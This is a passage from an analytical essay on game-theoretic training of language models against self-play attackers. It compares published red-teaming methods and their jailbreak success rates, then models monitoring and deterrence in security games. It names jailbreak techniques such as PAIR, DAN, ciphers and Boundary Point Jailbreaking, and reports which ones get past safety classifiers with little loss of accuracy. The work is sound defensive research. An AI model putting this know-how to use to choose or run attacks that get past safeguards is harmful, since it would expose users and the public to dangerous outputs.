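3. The average score on every prompt is therefore at least 0. If the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, that reply can't be unsafe, because it would score −1.

The game has an equilibrium because Liu and colleagues limit prompts and replies to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). That makes the number of possible prompts and replies finite, so von Neumann's theorem applies without the extra work that images required.

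However, language models usually choose their replies at random, and then the third step guarantees only a good average. Suppose there are two prompts. On the first, the best the defender can do is refuse and score 0. On the second, a helpful answer scores 1, but the defender gives an unsafe one 40 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.2. The attacker always sends the first prompt because the defender scores lower on it. The defender never receives the second, so its unsafe answers there don't lower its score. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though the defender is unsafe on the second prompt.

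Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Refusal is always available and never scores below zero, so the best possible score on any prompt is at least zero. If the defender sometimes gave a reply that scored less than the best, it could raise its average by dropping that reply. Every reply it might give therefore earns the best possible score, and none is unsafe. In the example, the defender would have to answer the second prompt safely every time.

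This proof doesn't use the attacker's payoff, so the stronger guarantee holds whether or not the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues do need a zero-sum game, because their second step assumes the attacker wants the defender's score to be low. But Wen and colleagues come close to assuming what they prove, since a defender that gives the best reply to every possible prompt is already safe by the judge's standard. In practice, training improves the defender mainly on prompts like those it has seen, so the attacker's payoff matters because it determines which prompts the defender sees.

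Both guarantees also assume that the judge makes no mistakes. If the classifier overlooks some kind of harmful reply, the defender can keep giving it at equilibrium. The attacker earns nothing for provoking such a reply, so self-play gives it no incentive to look for one. Liu and colleagues present evidence that their defender did not simply learn WildGuard's quirks. A version trained with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, still did well when WildGuard graded it, and other judges also found fewer successful attacks. These checks would not detect a weakness that all the judges share.

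Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. Joint training can also cycle without converging. They note that the defender's replies are harmless in nearly 100 per cent of training games, but in those games the defender faces only its own attacker. Many prompts still elicit harmful replies, which none would do at a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

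The rewards in training also differ from those in the theorem because they include bonuses that are not zero-sum. Both roles earn a bonus for following the required format, and the attacker earns another when the classifier puts the rewritten prompt in the same category as the seed. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues interpret these bonuses as soft versions of rules about which strategies each side may use, and argue that the theorem applies unchanged to a game with those rules. But the guarantee then covers only attacks that obey the rules, and human attackers can break them. One rule forbids the defender to refuse harmless requests, which rules out the refuse-everything strategy used in the first step of the proof. A defender that answers harmless requests safely and refuses the rest could replace it in the proof if every harmless request has a safe answer.

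Another training term penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point, which helps keep its text readable. Paulus and colleagues derive a formula for the best defender under such a penalty. The formula leaves some probability on every reply the starting model might have given, so unsafe replies become rarer but not impossible. Liu and colleagues use a small penalty, while Wen and colleagues set theirs to zero.

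### What self-play achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One was a Llama model whose safety training had already been removed. The table shows results before and after Self-RedTeam training on two collections of disguised harmful prompts, WildJailbreak and HarmBench, and on harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks.

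| Model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed (%) | HarmBench attacks that succeed (%) | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 |

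These are large reductions, but attacks from WildJailbreak still work about half the time on two of the models. The improvements of up to 95 per cent cited in the paper's abstract occur on plain harmful requests, which the models already refused most of the time. On one such test, the ordinary Llama model's failure rate fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent.

Training both roles together also produced more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used one tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. The self-play attacks were 17.8 per cent more diverse by a standard measure of difference in meaning.

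Self-play helped the defender too. On Qwen2.5-14B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2 per cent of the time after self-play, compared with 50.5 per cent after otherwise similar training on a fixed set of prompts. The gap was smaller on HarmBench (6.4 against 8.4 per cent). This comparison supports training against an attacker that adapts, but it doesn't test the zero-sum payoff, because neither version used a different one.

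The game's payoff also leaves out most of what people want from a language model. Self-play with hidden reasoning and no other training cut the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues raised it to 38.1 per cent by mixing in ordinary examples of good replies, but this made the model somewhat less resistant to attacks.

### The gibberish objection

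Paulus and colleagues use a different reward in their method, AdvGame. When a request is harmful, the judge prefers the reply that better deflects it by engaging politely and offering safe information on a related subject. When a request is harmless, the judge prefers the reply that complies better. They object to negating this reward because an attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer.

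Their solution is to swap the two criteria. The attacker now earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so to win it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The table illustrates the difference with made-up scores out of ten for replies to a harmful request.

| Reply | Defender's reward (deflection) | Attacker's reward, negated | Attacker's reward, swapped (compliance) |
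|---|---|---|---|
| Polite deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0 | 9 |

With the negated reward, the attacker gets the same reward for provoking gibberish as for a real jailbreak. Gibberish is probably also easier to provoke, so the attacker may never learn to write the prompts that the defender needs to practise on. With the swapped reward, the attacker is rewarded only when the defender complies. The two sides' rewards no longer have a constant sum, so the game is general-sum.

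This is a good argument against negating a score for quality, but it is much weaker against Liu and colleagues, whose classifier labels harm and refusal. Suppose the classifier labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, as it should. With the reward sizes from MAGIC, when the request is harmful, the attacker gets −0.5 if the defender replies with gibberish and 1.5 if it gives a harmful answer. When the request is harmless, gibberish gives the attacker its worst possible score, −1.5. The attacker therefore still has a strong reason to look for real jailbreaks, even though the game is zero-sum. The defender, however, could answer harmless requests with gibberish and still earn the full reward, because it earns that for any reply to them that is neither harmful nor a refusal.

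Changing the payoff also doesn't change how an ideal defender should behave. Paulus and colleagues observe that, in their game, the defender's best reply to a given prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. The attacker's reward, like the attack in Robey and colleagues' image experiments, is a means of finding useful failures, so the developer can choose whichever reward works best, even if it doesn't describe what a criminal wants.

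### The case for keeping the rewards opposed

A third group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), defends the zero-sum payoff on practical grounds in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*. They too use one model for both roles. Their judge rates how badly a reply breaks the rules, from 1 for a proper refusal to 5 for complete compliance. The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4, so the two add up to 1. This constant doesn't change the best way to play, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. The attacker gains nothing from gibberish here either, as long as the judge doesn't count it as a violation.

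Wang and colleagues argue that tying the rewards together stabilises self-play and prevents degenerate solutions in which both sides improve at once. The second claim is true by arithmetic, since one reward can rise only if the other falls. This constraint may help when both roles share parameters, because a single model could otherwise learn to produce exchanges that score well in both roles without making the defender safer.

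But sharing parameters causes a problem of its own. Wang and colleagues write the training objective as a weighted sum of the two rewards, with weight *λ* on the attacker's. Because the rewards add up to 1, the sum for any exchange is

$$\lambda\, r_{\text{att}} + r_{\text{def}} = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{def}}.$$

If *λ* is 1, this is always 1, and the model has nothing to improve. If *λ* is below 1, the best policy is for the attacker to help the defender by writing weak attacks. A training algorithm can avoid this by scoring each role's text only by that role's reward. Liu and colleagues do this and also scale the two roles' rewards separately, which they found critical when a single model had to learn from opposite signals.

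Paulus and colleagues avoid the problem by training two separate models. They add that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues also separate the models, because they expect opposite objectives to pull shared parameters in conflicting directions.

Stable training doesn't seem to require a zero-sum game. Using the same swapped rewards, Paulus and colleagues got smooth training from two learning algorithms and large fluctuations from a third, so stability in their experiments depended on the algorithm.

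### How much of the difference comes from the payoff

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on two models. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeed, so lower is better there, and higher is better in the remaining rows. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words, MMLU tests general knowledge, and Arena-Hard compares the quality of replies to difficult requests.

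| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN attacks | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest attacks | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| WildJailbreak harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
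| XSTest harmless requests answered | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame performs clearly better on Qwen. It also performs better in most rows on Llama, but two weaknesses remain there. DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks from the internet, still works 42 per cent of the time, and the model now refuses 30 per cent of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

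The Llama comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues trained the Llama version themselves from the public code, and it answered only 72.8 per cent of the suspicious-looking harmless requests, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 93.6 per cent for theirs. Paulus and colleagues used the published model for Qwen, but computing power may still explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues trained on four processors for two to four hours, while Paulus and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours on sixteen of the same type.

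AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in much more than the payoff. It uses separate models for attacker and defender, and its judge compares two replies side by side instead of scoring each alone. It generates its training text with a running average of each model's recent versions, which smooths out sudden changes. Paulus and colleagues removed some of these features one at a time on Qwen. They also tested a simpler version that keeps the swapped rewards and separate models but learns from individual scores, as Self-RedTeam does. The figures are again percentages of attacks that succeed.

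| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame, simpler version | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame, full | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Full, but scoring replies one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Full, but without the running average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| Full, but with a fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

None of these versions negates the attacker's reward while keeping everything else the same, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the payoff. The simpler version comes closest. It beats Self-RedTeam by 1.9 points on HarmBench, out of a total gap of 12.1, and by 18.8 points on WildJailbreak, out of 32.6. Even those gains can't be attributed to the new payoff alone, because the simpler version also uses separate models and differs in other parts of its training. Without the running average, AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam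 on both tests despite its swapped rewards.

The fixed attacker is the most informative case because it learned only to produce prompts in the right format, so no reward for jailbreaking, negated or swapped, affected it. The defender trained against it still kept almost all of AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and about three-quarters of it on WildJailbreak. Most of AdvGame's advantage therefore can't come from training the attacker with swapped rewards. The swap could still explain more if Self-RedTeam's negated reward were worse than no jailbreaking reward. That seems unlikely, because Liu and colleagues' defenders did better when trained against an adaptive attacker than on fixed prompts.

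MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and defender but keeps the core payoff zero-sum. Wen and colleagues first taught the attacker twenty ways of rewriting a request, using examples with reasoning written by a stronger model, and then trained the two sides in alternation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of WildGuardTest attacks fell from 36.5 to 2.3 per cent, compared with 25.5 per cent for Self-RedTeam. The same classifier provided the training rewards and graded this test, so the result probably overstates MAGIC's improvement. With GPT-4o as the judge, the difference was much smaller, with unmodified HarmBench requests succeeding 13.4 per cent of the time against MAGIC and 19.4 per cent against Self-RedTeam. Still, the zero-sum payoff evidently didn't prevent a large improvement.

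In MAGIC, an attacker that learns seems to help mostly by reducing needless refusals. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker, 12.7 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 19.8 per cent under the full method. But the defender also answered fewer of XSTest's harmless questions (81.2 per cent against 94.5), and its win rate for general helpfulness was lower (23.5 per cent against 33.2).

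All four papers tested Qwen2.5-7B against PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps revising a prompt in response to the target's replies. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, but comparing figures from different papers is not a reliable way to rank the methods.

| Who ran the test | No added defence (%) | Self-RedTeam (%) | Their own method, if different (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.5 | 18.5 | |
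| Paulus and colleagues | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 80.4 | | 2.4 |

The undefended model's failure rate ranges from 30.5 to 80.4 per cent across the three tests, so they differ greatly in difficulty or in what they count as a success. Self-RedTeam cuts the rate by 39 per cent in its developers' own test, but by 28 and 17 per cent in the other two. Wang and colleagues report the lowest rate for their own method, but they also store past failures and retrain on them, so we can't attribute that result to the zero-sum reward alone.

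A direct test would be to train AdvGame once with swapped rewards and once with negated ones, keeping the models, judge, learning algorithm and computing budget the same. Counting how often the negated version produces gibberish would also show whether the problem that motivated the swap occurs in practice. Until someone runs that test, there is stronger experimental support for making a model safer through the choice of learning algorithm and judge than through the choice between a zero-sum and a general-sum payoff.

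## When do the attacker's gains mirror the defender's losses?

A developer who trains a model against a simulated attacker can give that attacker any payoff that makes the training work, but real attackers have their own payoffs. They spend time and money that the defender never receives, and they may not want what the defender most fears losing. Defenders also lose things that no attacker receives, such as the hours staff waste on false alarms. Hardly any real contest is exactly zero-sum, but some of these differences don't invalidate a zero-sum analysis.

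### Costs that leave the equilibria alone

Let *L*(*d*, *a*) be the damage when the defender chooses defence *d* and the attacker chooses attack *a*. The defender loses this amount and the attacker gains it. The defence also costs the defender *c*(*d*), and the attack costs the attacker *k*(*a*), so the payoffs are

$$\text{defender: } -L(d,a)-c(d), \qquad \text{attacker: } L(d,a)-k(a).$$

The two payoffs add up to −*c*(*d*) − *k*(*a*), which is usually not zero. If we add *k*(*a*) to the defender's payoff and *c*(*d*) to the attacker's, they sum to zero. Neither player's best responses change, because each added term depends only on the other player's choice and so raises the payoff from all of a player's own options by the same amount. The adjusted game therefore has the same Nash equilibria as the original.

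This works for any cost that depends on only one side's choice, such as the price of the attacker's rented computers. The cost of false alarms also qualifies, because it depends only on the defence as long as ordinary users set off the monitor at the same rate whether or not anyone is attacking. Such costs can still change which strategies are in equilibrium, so the analyst has to include them in the table, but zero-sum methods will still solve the game.

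Suppose the company has only its model weights to protect, worth 6 as before, and can turn its monitor on or off each day. When on, the monitor stops any theft but causes false alarms that cost 1 a day. An attack costs the attacker 2. Each cell gives the company's loss, then the attacker's gain.

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor on | 1, −2 | 1, 0 |
| Monitor off | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

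In the Nash equilibrium, the monitor is on two-thirds of the time and the attacker attacks one day in six. An attack then gains 6 × 1/3 − 2 = 0 on average, the same as staying away, and the company loses 1 on average whether the monitor is on or off. To get the adjusted game, we subtract 2 from the company's loss whenever the attacker attacks and add 1 to the attacker's gain whenever the monitor is on. The two numbers in each cell become equal:

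| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor on | −1 | 1 |
| Monitor off | 4 | 0 |

This zero-sum game has the same solution, with probabilities of two-thirds and one-sixth. But its value is 2/3, whereas in the real game the company loses 1 and the attacker gains 0. The adjusted game also doesn't show the company's safest strategy, which is to leave the monitor on every day so that it never loses more than 1. If the monitor is on only two-thirds of the time and someone attacks every day, the company loses 2.67 on average.

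In 1978, Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial identified which games have a zero-sum equivalent of this kind and called them strategically zero-sum. As Korzhyk and colleagues present the test, a game qualifies if there are positive numbers *u* and *v* for which *uA* + *vB* is the sum of a part that depends only on the defender's move and a part that depends only on the attacker's, where *A* is the table of the defender's payoffs and *B* is the attacker's. The example passes with *u* = *v* = 1. For larger tables, *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) describes an earlier algorithm that finds the equivalent zero-sum game in a number of steps proportional to *m*³*n*³, where *m* and *n* are the numbers of moves.

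Any two-by-two game in which the best responses form a cycle passes the test, because a suitable ratio of *u* to *v* always exists. A game with more moves can fail. Korzhyk and colleagues show that this happens in their game of three equally attractive targets, where the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker, depending on the target. In the combined table, the cells where the defender guards the right target contain *u*, 2*u* and 3*u*, and all the others *v*. If the table split into two parts as required, then for any two targets the two "caught" cells would have the same total as the two "missed" cells. This would require 3*u* = 2*v* for the first two targets and 5*u* = 2*v* for the last two, which is impossible when *u* is positive.

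A fine that the attacker pays only when caught also depends on both sides' choices. Adding this fine to a game with three assets of different values makes the game fail the test.

A stricter condition is that the two sides rank all outcomes, including gambles between them, in opposite orders. Robert Aumann claimed in 1961 that games meeting this condition are equivalent to zero-sum games. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* describes a 2009 literature search that found the claim repeated many times without a formal proof, and *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) discusses it as a "folk theorem". The monitoring game doesn't meet the condition, because both sides would rather have the monitor off and no attack than the monitor on and a failed attack.

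### Deterrence disappears from the adjusted game

That shared preference makes the adjusted game misleading once the defender can commit to a strategy first. Adding *k*(*a*) to the defender's payoff credits the defender with the attacker's expenses. This is harmless while the defender takes the attack as given. But if the defender's strategy affects whether the attacker attacks, the defender loses the credit when the attacker stays away, and that loss cancels the benefit of deterrence.

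Suppose the company commits to running the monitor on slightly more than two-thirds of days, chosen at random, and the attacker learns this. An attack then loses money on average, so the attacker stays away. The company loses only what false alarms cost it, about 0.67 a day, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium. In the adjusted game, the company loses 2/3 with or without commitment, so commitment looks worthless.

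The recommended defence can change too. Suppose false alarms cost 7 a day. The monitor then costs more than the theft it prevents, so a company that can't commit never turns it on, the attacker attacks every day, and the company loses 6 a day. The adjusted game also recommends leaving the monitor off. But a company that can commit to monitoring on just over two-thirds of days deters every attack and loses about 4.67 a day. It does better by running the monitor, even though the monitor costs more per day than the asset is worth, because the threat of monitoring also deters attacks on days when the monitor is off.

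Korzhyk and colleagues note that a defender who commits to a strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, provided the attacker breaks ties in her favour, because she can always commit to her Nash strategy. The commitment has to be binding, as in Conitzer's example, because the company could save 7 by leaving the monitor off on a day when nobody attacks.

### An attacker who wants the other asset

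In the two-asset game, suppose the attacker is a fraud ring that can sell customer data but has little use for a model. It values the logs at 6 and the weights at 3, while the company's losses are still 3 for the logs and 6 for the weights. Each cell of this reversed-value game again gives the company's loss, then the attacker's gain.

| | Attacker goes for the weights | Attacker goes for the logs |
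|---|---|---|
| Monitor on the weights | 0, 0 | 3, 6 |
| Monitor on the logs | 6, 3 | 0, 0 |

The game passes Moulin and Vial's test, again with *u* = *v* = 1, so it has the same Nash equilibria as some zero-sum game. That zero-sum game differs from the two-asset game, in which the attacker's gains equal the company's losses. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in single-target security games like this one, the defender's Nash strategies are those of a zero-sum game built from the attacker's gains. The defender's own losses affect only how often the attacker chooses each target.

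An analyst can therefore build two different zero-sum games from the same contest. The game built from the company's losses gives the minimax strategy, which puts the monitor on the weights two-thirds of the time. The game built from the attacker's gains gives the condition 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p*, so the Nash strategy puts the monitor on the weights only one-third of the time.

At *p* = 1/3, the attacker gains 2 on average from either target, but the company loses 1 from an attack on the logs and 4 from an attack on the weights. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker picks the weights a third of the time, so the company's expected loss is 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2.

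The company also loses 2 with the minimax strategy, whatever the attacker chooses. The Nash strategy therefore has the same average loss, but its worst-case loss is twice as large. The averages are equal because the attacker's equilibrium probabilities make the company's average loss 2 whichever strategy it uses.

Game theorists have disagreed about what to do in such cases. John Harsanyi proposed in 1966 that players should use their cautious strategies when the Nash equilibrium gives them no more than those strategies guarantee. In *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972), Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler did not know what to recommend, although the cautious strategies seemed preferable to them. (The paper also casts doubt on minimax in some zero-sum games that unfold over several moves.) The objection to the cautious strategies is that they aren't an equilibrium. An attacker who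 expects the company to watch the weights two-thirds of the time will always take the logs, and a company that foresees this would move the monitor to the logs.

That objection should not worry a security team much, because the guarantee of 2 holds even against an attacker who predicts the strategy.

Commitment is a better reason to watch the logs more often. If the company commits to *p* = 1/3 and the attacker breaks the tie by taking the logs, the company's expected loss is only 1. This outcome, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, uses the same company strategy as the Nash equilibrium and halves the expected loss, but only if the attacker breaks the tie that way. The company can remove the tie by watching the weights 35 per cent of the time. The attacker then expects 2.10 from the logs and 1.95 from the weights, and the company's expected loss rises only to 1.05. But if the attacker values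 the weights at 3.3 rather than the 3 the company estimated, the weights become the better target and the company's expected loss is 3.9.

### Why the best commitment is usually fragile

The reversed-value game is typical in this respect. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure or both mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a pure optimal commitment is also stable with probability one.

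The reversed-value game shows the geometry behind the proof. The attacker prefers the weights when *p* is below 1/3 and the logs when it is above 1/3, which divides the possible values of *p* into two regions. Within each region the attacker's reply is fixed, so the company's expected loss is a straight line and is lowest at one end. The lowest point overall must therefore be at 0 or 1, which are pure strategies, or at the border, 1/3. The attacker is indifferent at the border, but the company would be indifferent there too only by a coincidence in the payoffs. The same argument applies with more moves, except that the regions become many-sided shapes and the optimum is at a corner.

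In a zero-sum game, the coincidence always happens, so every strong Stackelberg equilibrium is stable, as Bulinski and colleagues point out. This is consistent with their theorem, because a randomly drawn game has zero probability of being zero-sum.

An earlier result by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir is more reassuring. In almost all games, the leader can get as close as she likes to the optimal payoff even if ties break against her. She does this by moving slightly away from the border, as the company did with its 35 per cent. Bulinski and colleagues accept this but reply that the closer she stays to the border, the smaller the mistake needed to send the attacker the wrong way. The defender may not be able to move away at all if her resources come in fixed bundles, such as guards who must cover two sites together.

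How much this matters depends on how much the defender loses if the attacker chooses the other reply. Bulinski and colleagues call this loss the gap, and it is 3 in the reversed-value game. They prove that if the defender's payoffs are spread evenly between −*W* and *W*, the chance of a mixed optimum with a gap of at most Δ is at most proportional to Δ/*W*. Small gaps are therefore rare among random games with widely spread payoffs.

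But real contests aren't random draws, and many may be close to zero-sum. Suppose the attacker in the original two-asset game values the weights at 5.9, slightly less than the company's loss of 6. The attacker is then indifferent between the two targets at *p* = 0.663, where the company loses 2.02 from an attack on the weights and 1.99 from an attack on the logs. The equilibrium is unstable by the definition, but the two losses differ by only 0.03. The theorem is a reason to check the size of this gap before relying on a mixed commitment, but it doesn't show that every such commitment is dangerous.

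### Leaving a margin for error

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, give the defender a way to choose how far to step back from the tie. They assume that the attacker may pick any reply whose payoff is less than *δ* below the best one, and that among these the attacker picks the one that hurts the defender most. The defender chooses the strategy with the best result under that assumption. In symbols, with *u*ₗ and *u*_f for the leader's and follower's payoffs, the leader solves

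$$\max_x \; \min_{j \in B_\delta(x)} u_l(x,j), \quad\text{where}\quad B_\delta(x)=\Big\{j : u_f(x,j) > \max_{j'} u_f(x,j')-\delta\Big\}.$$

Gan and colleagues prove that the strict inequality guarantees a solution for every positive *δ*, and they give a small game that has none if replies exactly *δ* below the best also count. The cause of the attacker's deviation makes no difference, whether the attacker misread the defender's strategy or chose poorly, or the defender misjudged what the attacker wants.

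In the reversed-value game, the company wants the logs to be at least *δ* more attractive to the attacker than the weights, so it needs 6*p* − 3(1 − *p*) ≥ *δ*. The smallest *p* that works is (3 + *δ*)/9, and the company's loss is then 3*p*, or 1 + *δ*/3. The table shows how the margin *δ* raises the company's loss. Its last column gives the highest value the attacker could place on the weights, with the logs still worth 6, before the weights became the more attractive target.

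| *δ* | Time the monitor is on the weights (%) | Loss if the attacker takes the logs | Loss if the attacker takes the weights | Highest safe value of the weights to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 38.9 | 1.17 | 3.67 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 44.4 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 12.0 |

At *δ* = 3 the robust strategy is the minimax strategy, and a larger margin changes nothing because the company can already guarantee losing no more than 2. Gan and colleagues prove that, in general, the leader's payoff never rises as *δ* grows and always lies between the strong Stackelberg payoff and the payoff she could guarantee against any follower. The choice between Stackelberg and minimax therefore depends on how well the defender knows the attacker. A company that might be wrong by half about the value of the weights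 could choose *δ* = 1 and still lose a third less than under minimax.

They also bound how quickly the defender's payoff can fall, using what they call the inducibility gap. This is the largest margin by which the defender can make the attacker prefer the reply that is hardest to encourage. In the reversed-value game the gap is 3, because with the monitor always on the logs the attacker gets 3 from the weights and nothing from the logs. When all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and *δ* is smaller than the gap, the defender loses at most *δ* divided by the gap. In this game the bound is 2*δ* in the original units, while the defender actually loses *δ*/3.

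The two simpler strategies, strong Stackelberg and minimax, aren't always enough. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both fall short of the robust strategy by at least a quarter of the payoff scale. But robust strategies are hard to compute. Even finding a close approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The running time of their exact method doubles with each additional target, which makes it far more practical for a company with ten assets than for one with a thousand.

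*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) applies the same caution to a leader with several followers, whose responses to one another may have more than one equilibrium. The leader can't tell which equilibrium they will reach, so she plans for the one that is worst for her.

### What a jailbreak is worth to the attacker

These examples assume payoffs that are hard to measure. For language models, there is some evidence about one part of the attacker's payoff, which is how useful a jailbroken model's answers are. Tests of red-teaming methods usually count an attack as successful if the model gives a harmful answer. But the attacker needs a correct answer and gets nothing from gibberish, which is why Paulus and colleagues changed the attacker's reward in AdvGame.

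Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. It is hard to judge whether dangerous instructions would work, so they used harmless questions with known answers and made models refuse them. For some models they added an instruction or extra training to refuse mathematics or biology. For others they reworded school mathematics problems around alarming subjects, which triggered the models' existing safety training. They then applied eight jailbreaks and defined the tax as

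$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{normal accuracy}-\text{accuracy of jailbroken answers}}{\text{normal accuracy}},$$

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting a prompt, cut the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on school mathematics by up to 91 per cent, which would take it from solving 94 per cent of the problems to solving about 8 per cent of those it answered. Other jailbreaks, including one that fills the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced accuracy by almost nothing. How often a jailbreak worked had no clear relation to how much it lowered accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99 per cent of the time, yet jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 26 per cent.

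Newer models seem to lose less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. The average jailbreak tax was 33.1 per cent for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7 per cent for Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement with size among Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

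The two studies used different attacks, which may partly explain why their results differ. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study hide the request in a cipher, and the stronger Claude models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Their figures are the better guide to current models, although all the authors work at Anthropic and tested only its models.

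For a game-theoretic model, the average tax matters less than the tax on the attack a capable attacker would choose. Zhu and colleagues measured how often each jailbreak got past the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous biology requests. Complex ciphers got through 52 to 92 per cent of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got through 92 to 100 per cent of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent. If we multiply the chance of getting through by the share of accuracy that remains, the best cipher is worth about 0.61 to the attacker and the automated attack at least 0.87. An attacker who can run the automated attack will prefer it, and the attacker's gain will then be close to the success rate.

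The tax may be higher for harder tasks. Across all models, it averaged 21.8 per cent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40 per cent on average.

Even a large tax doesn't by itself make the game general-sum. If the defender cares only about the harm that attackers do with the answers, a useless answer reduces the defender's loss along with the attacker's gain. The payoffs stop mirroring each other when the defender also loses from the breach itself, for example because journalists report that the model gave instructions for a weapon, even if the instructions were wrong. In that case, the tax reduces the attacker's gain by a proportion, and only when the attack succeeds, so it also depends on the defence and isn't a separable cost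 like *k*(*a*). The effort of preparing an attack can be a separable cost.

Over-refusal is the defender's clearest loss that doesn't benefit the attacker, and it frustrates users whether or not anyone attacks. AdvGame training made Llama-3.1-8B much harder to jailbreak, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. If the model receives 100 such requests for every attack, the WildJailbreak results imply that, per attack, the training prevents about 0.52 successful jailbreaks and adds about 29 needless refusals. The training is then worthwhile only if a successful jailbreak does at least 55 times as much harm as a needless refusal, which is easy to believe if the jailbreak produces help with a weapon but much less so if it produces a rude joke.

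## Does it matter who moves first and what each side can see?

An attacker's payoffs determine which asset it wants, but its success also depends on what it knows about the defence. In the original two-asset game, the company loses 3 per attack if it always keeps the monitor on the weights, its best fixed position, and 2 on average if it randomises well. Being predictable therefore increases the company's average loss by 1 per attack.

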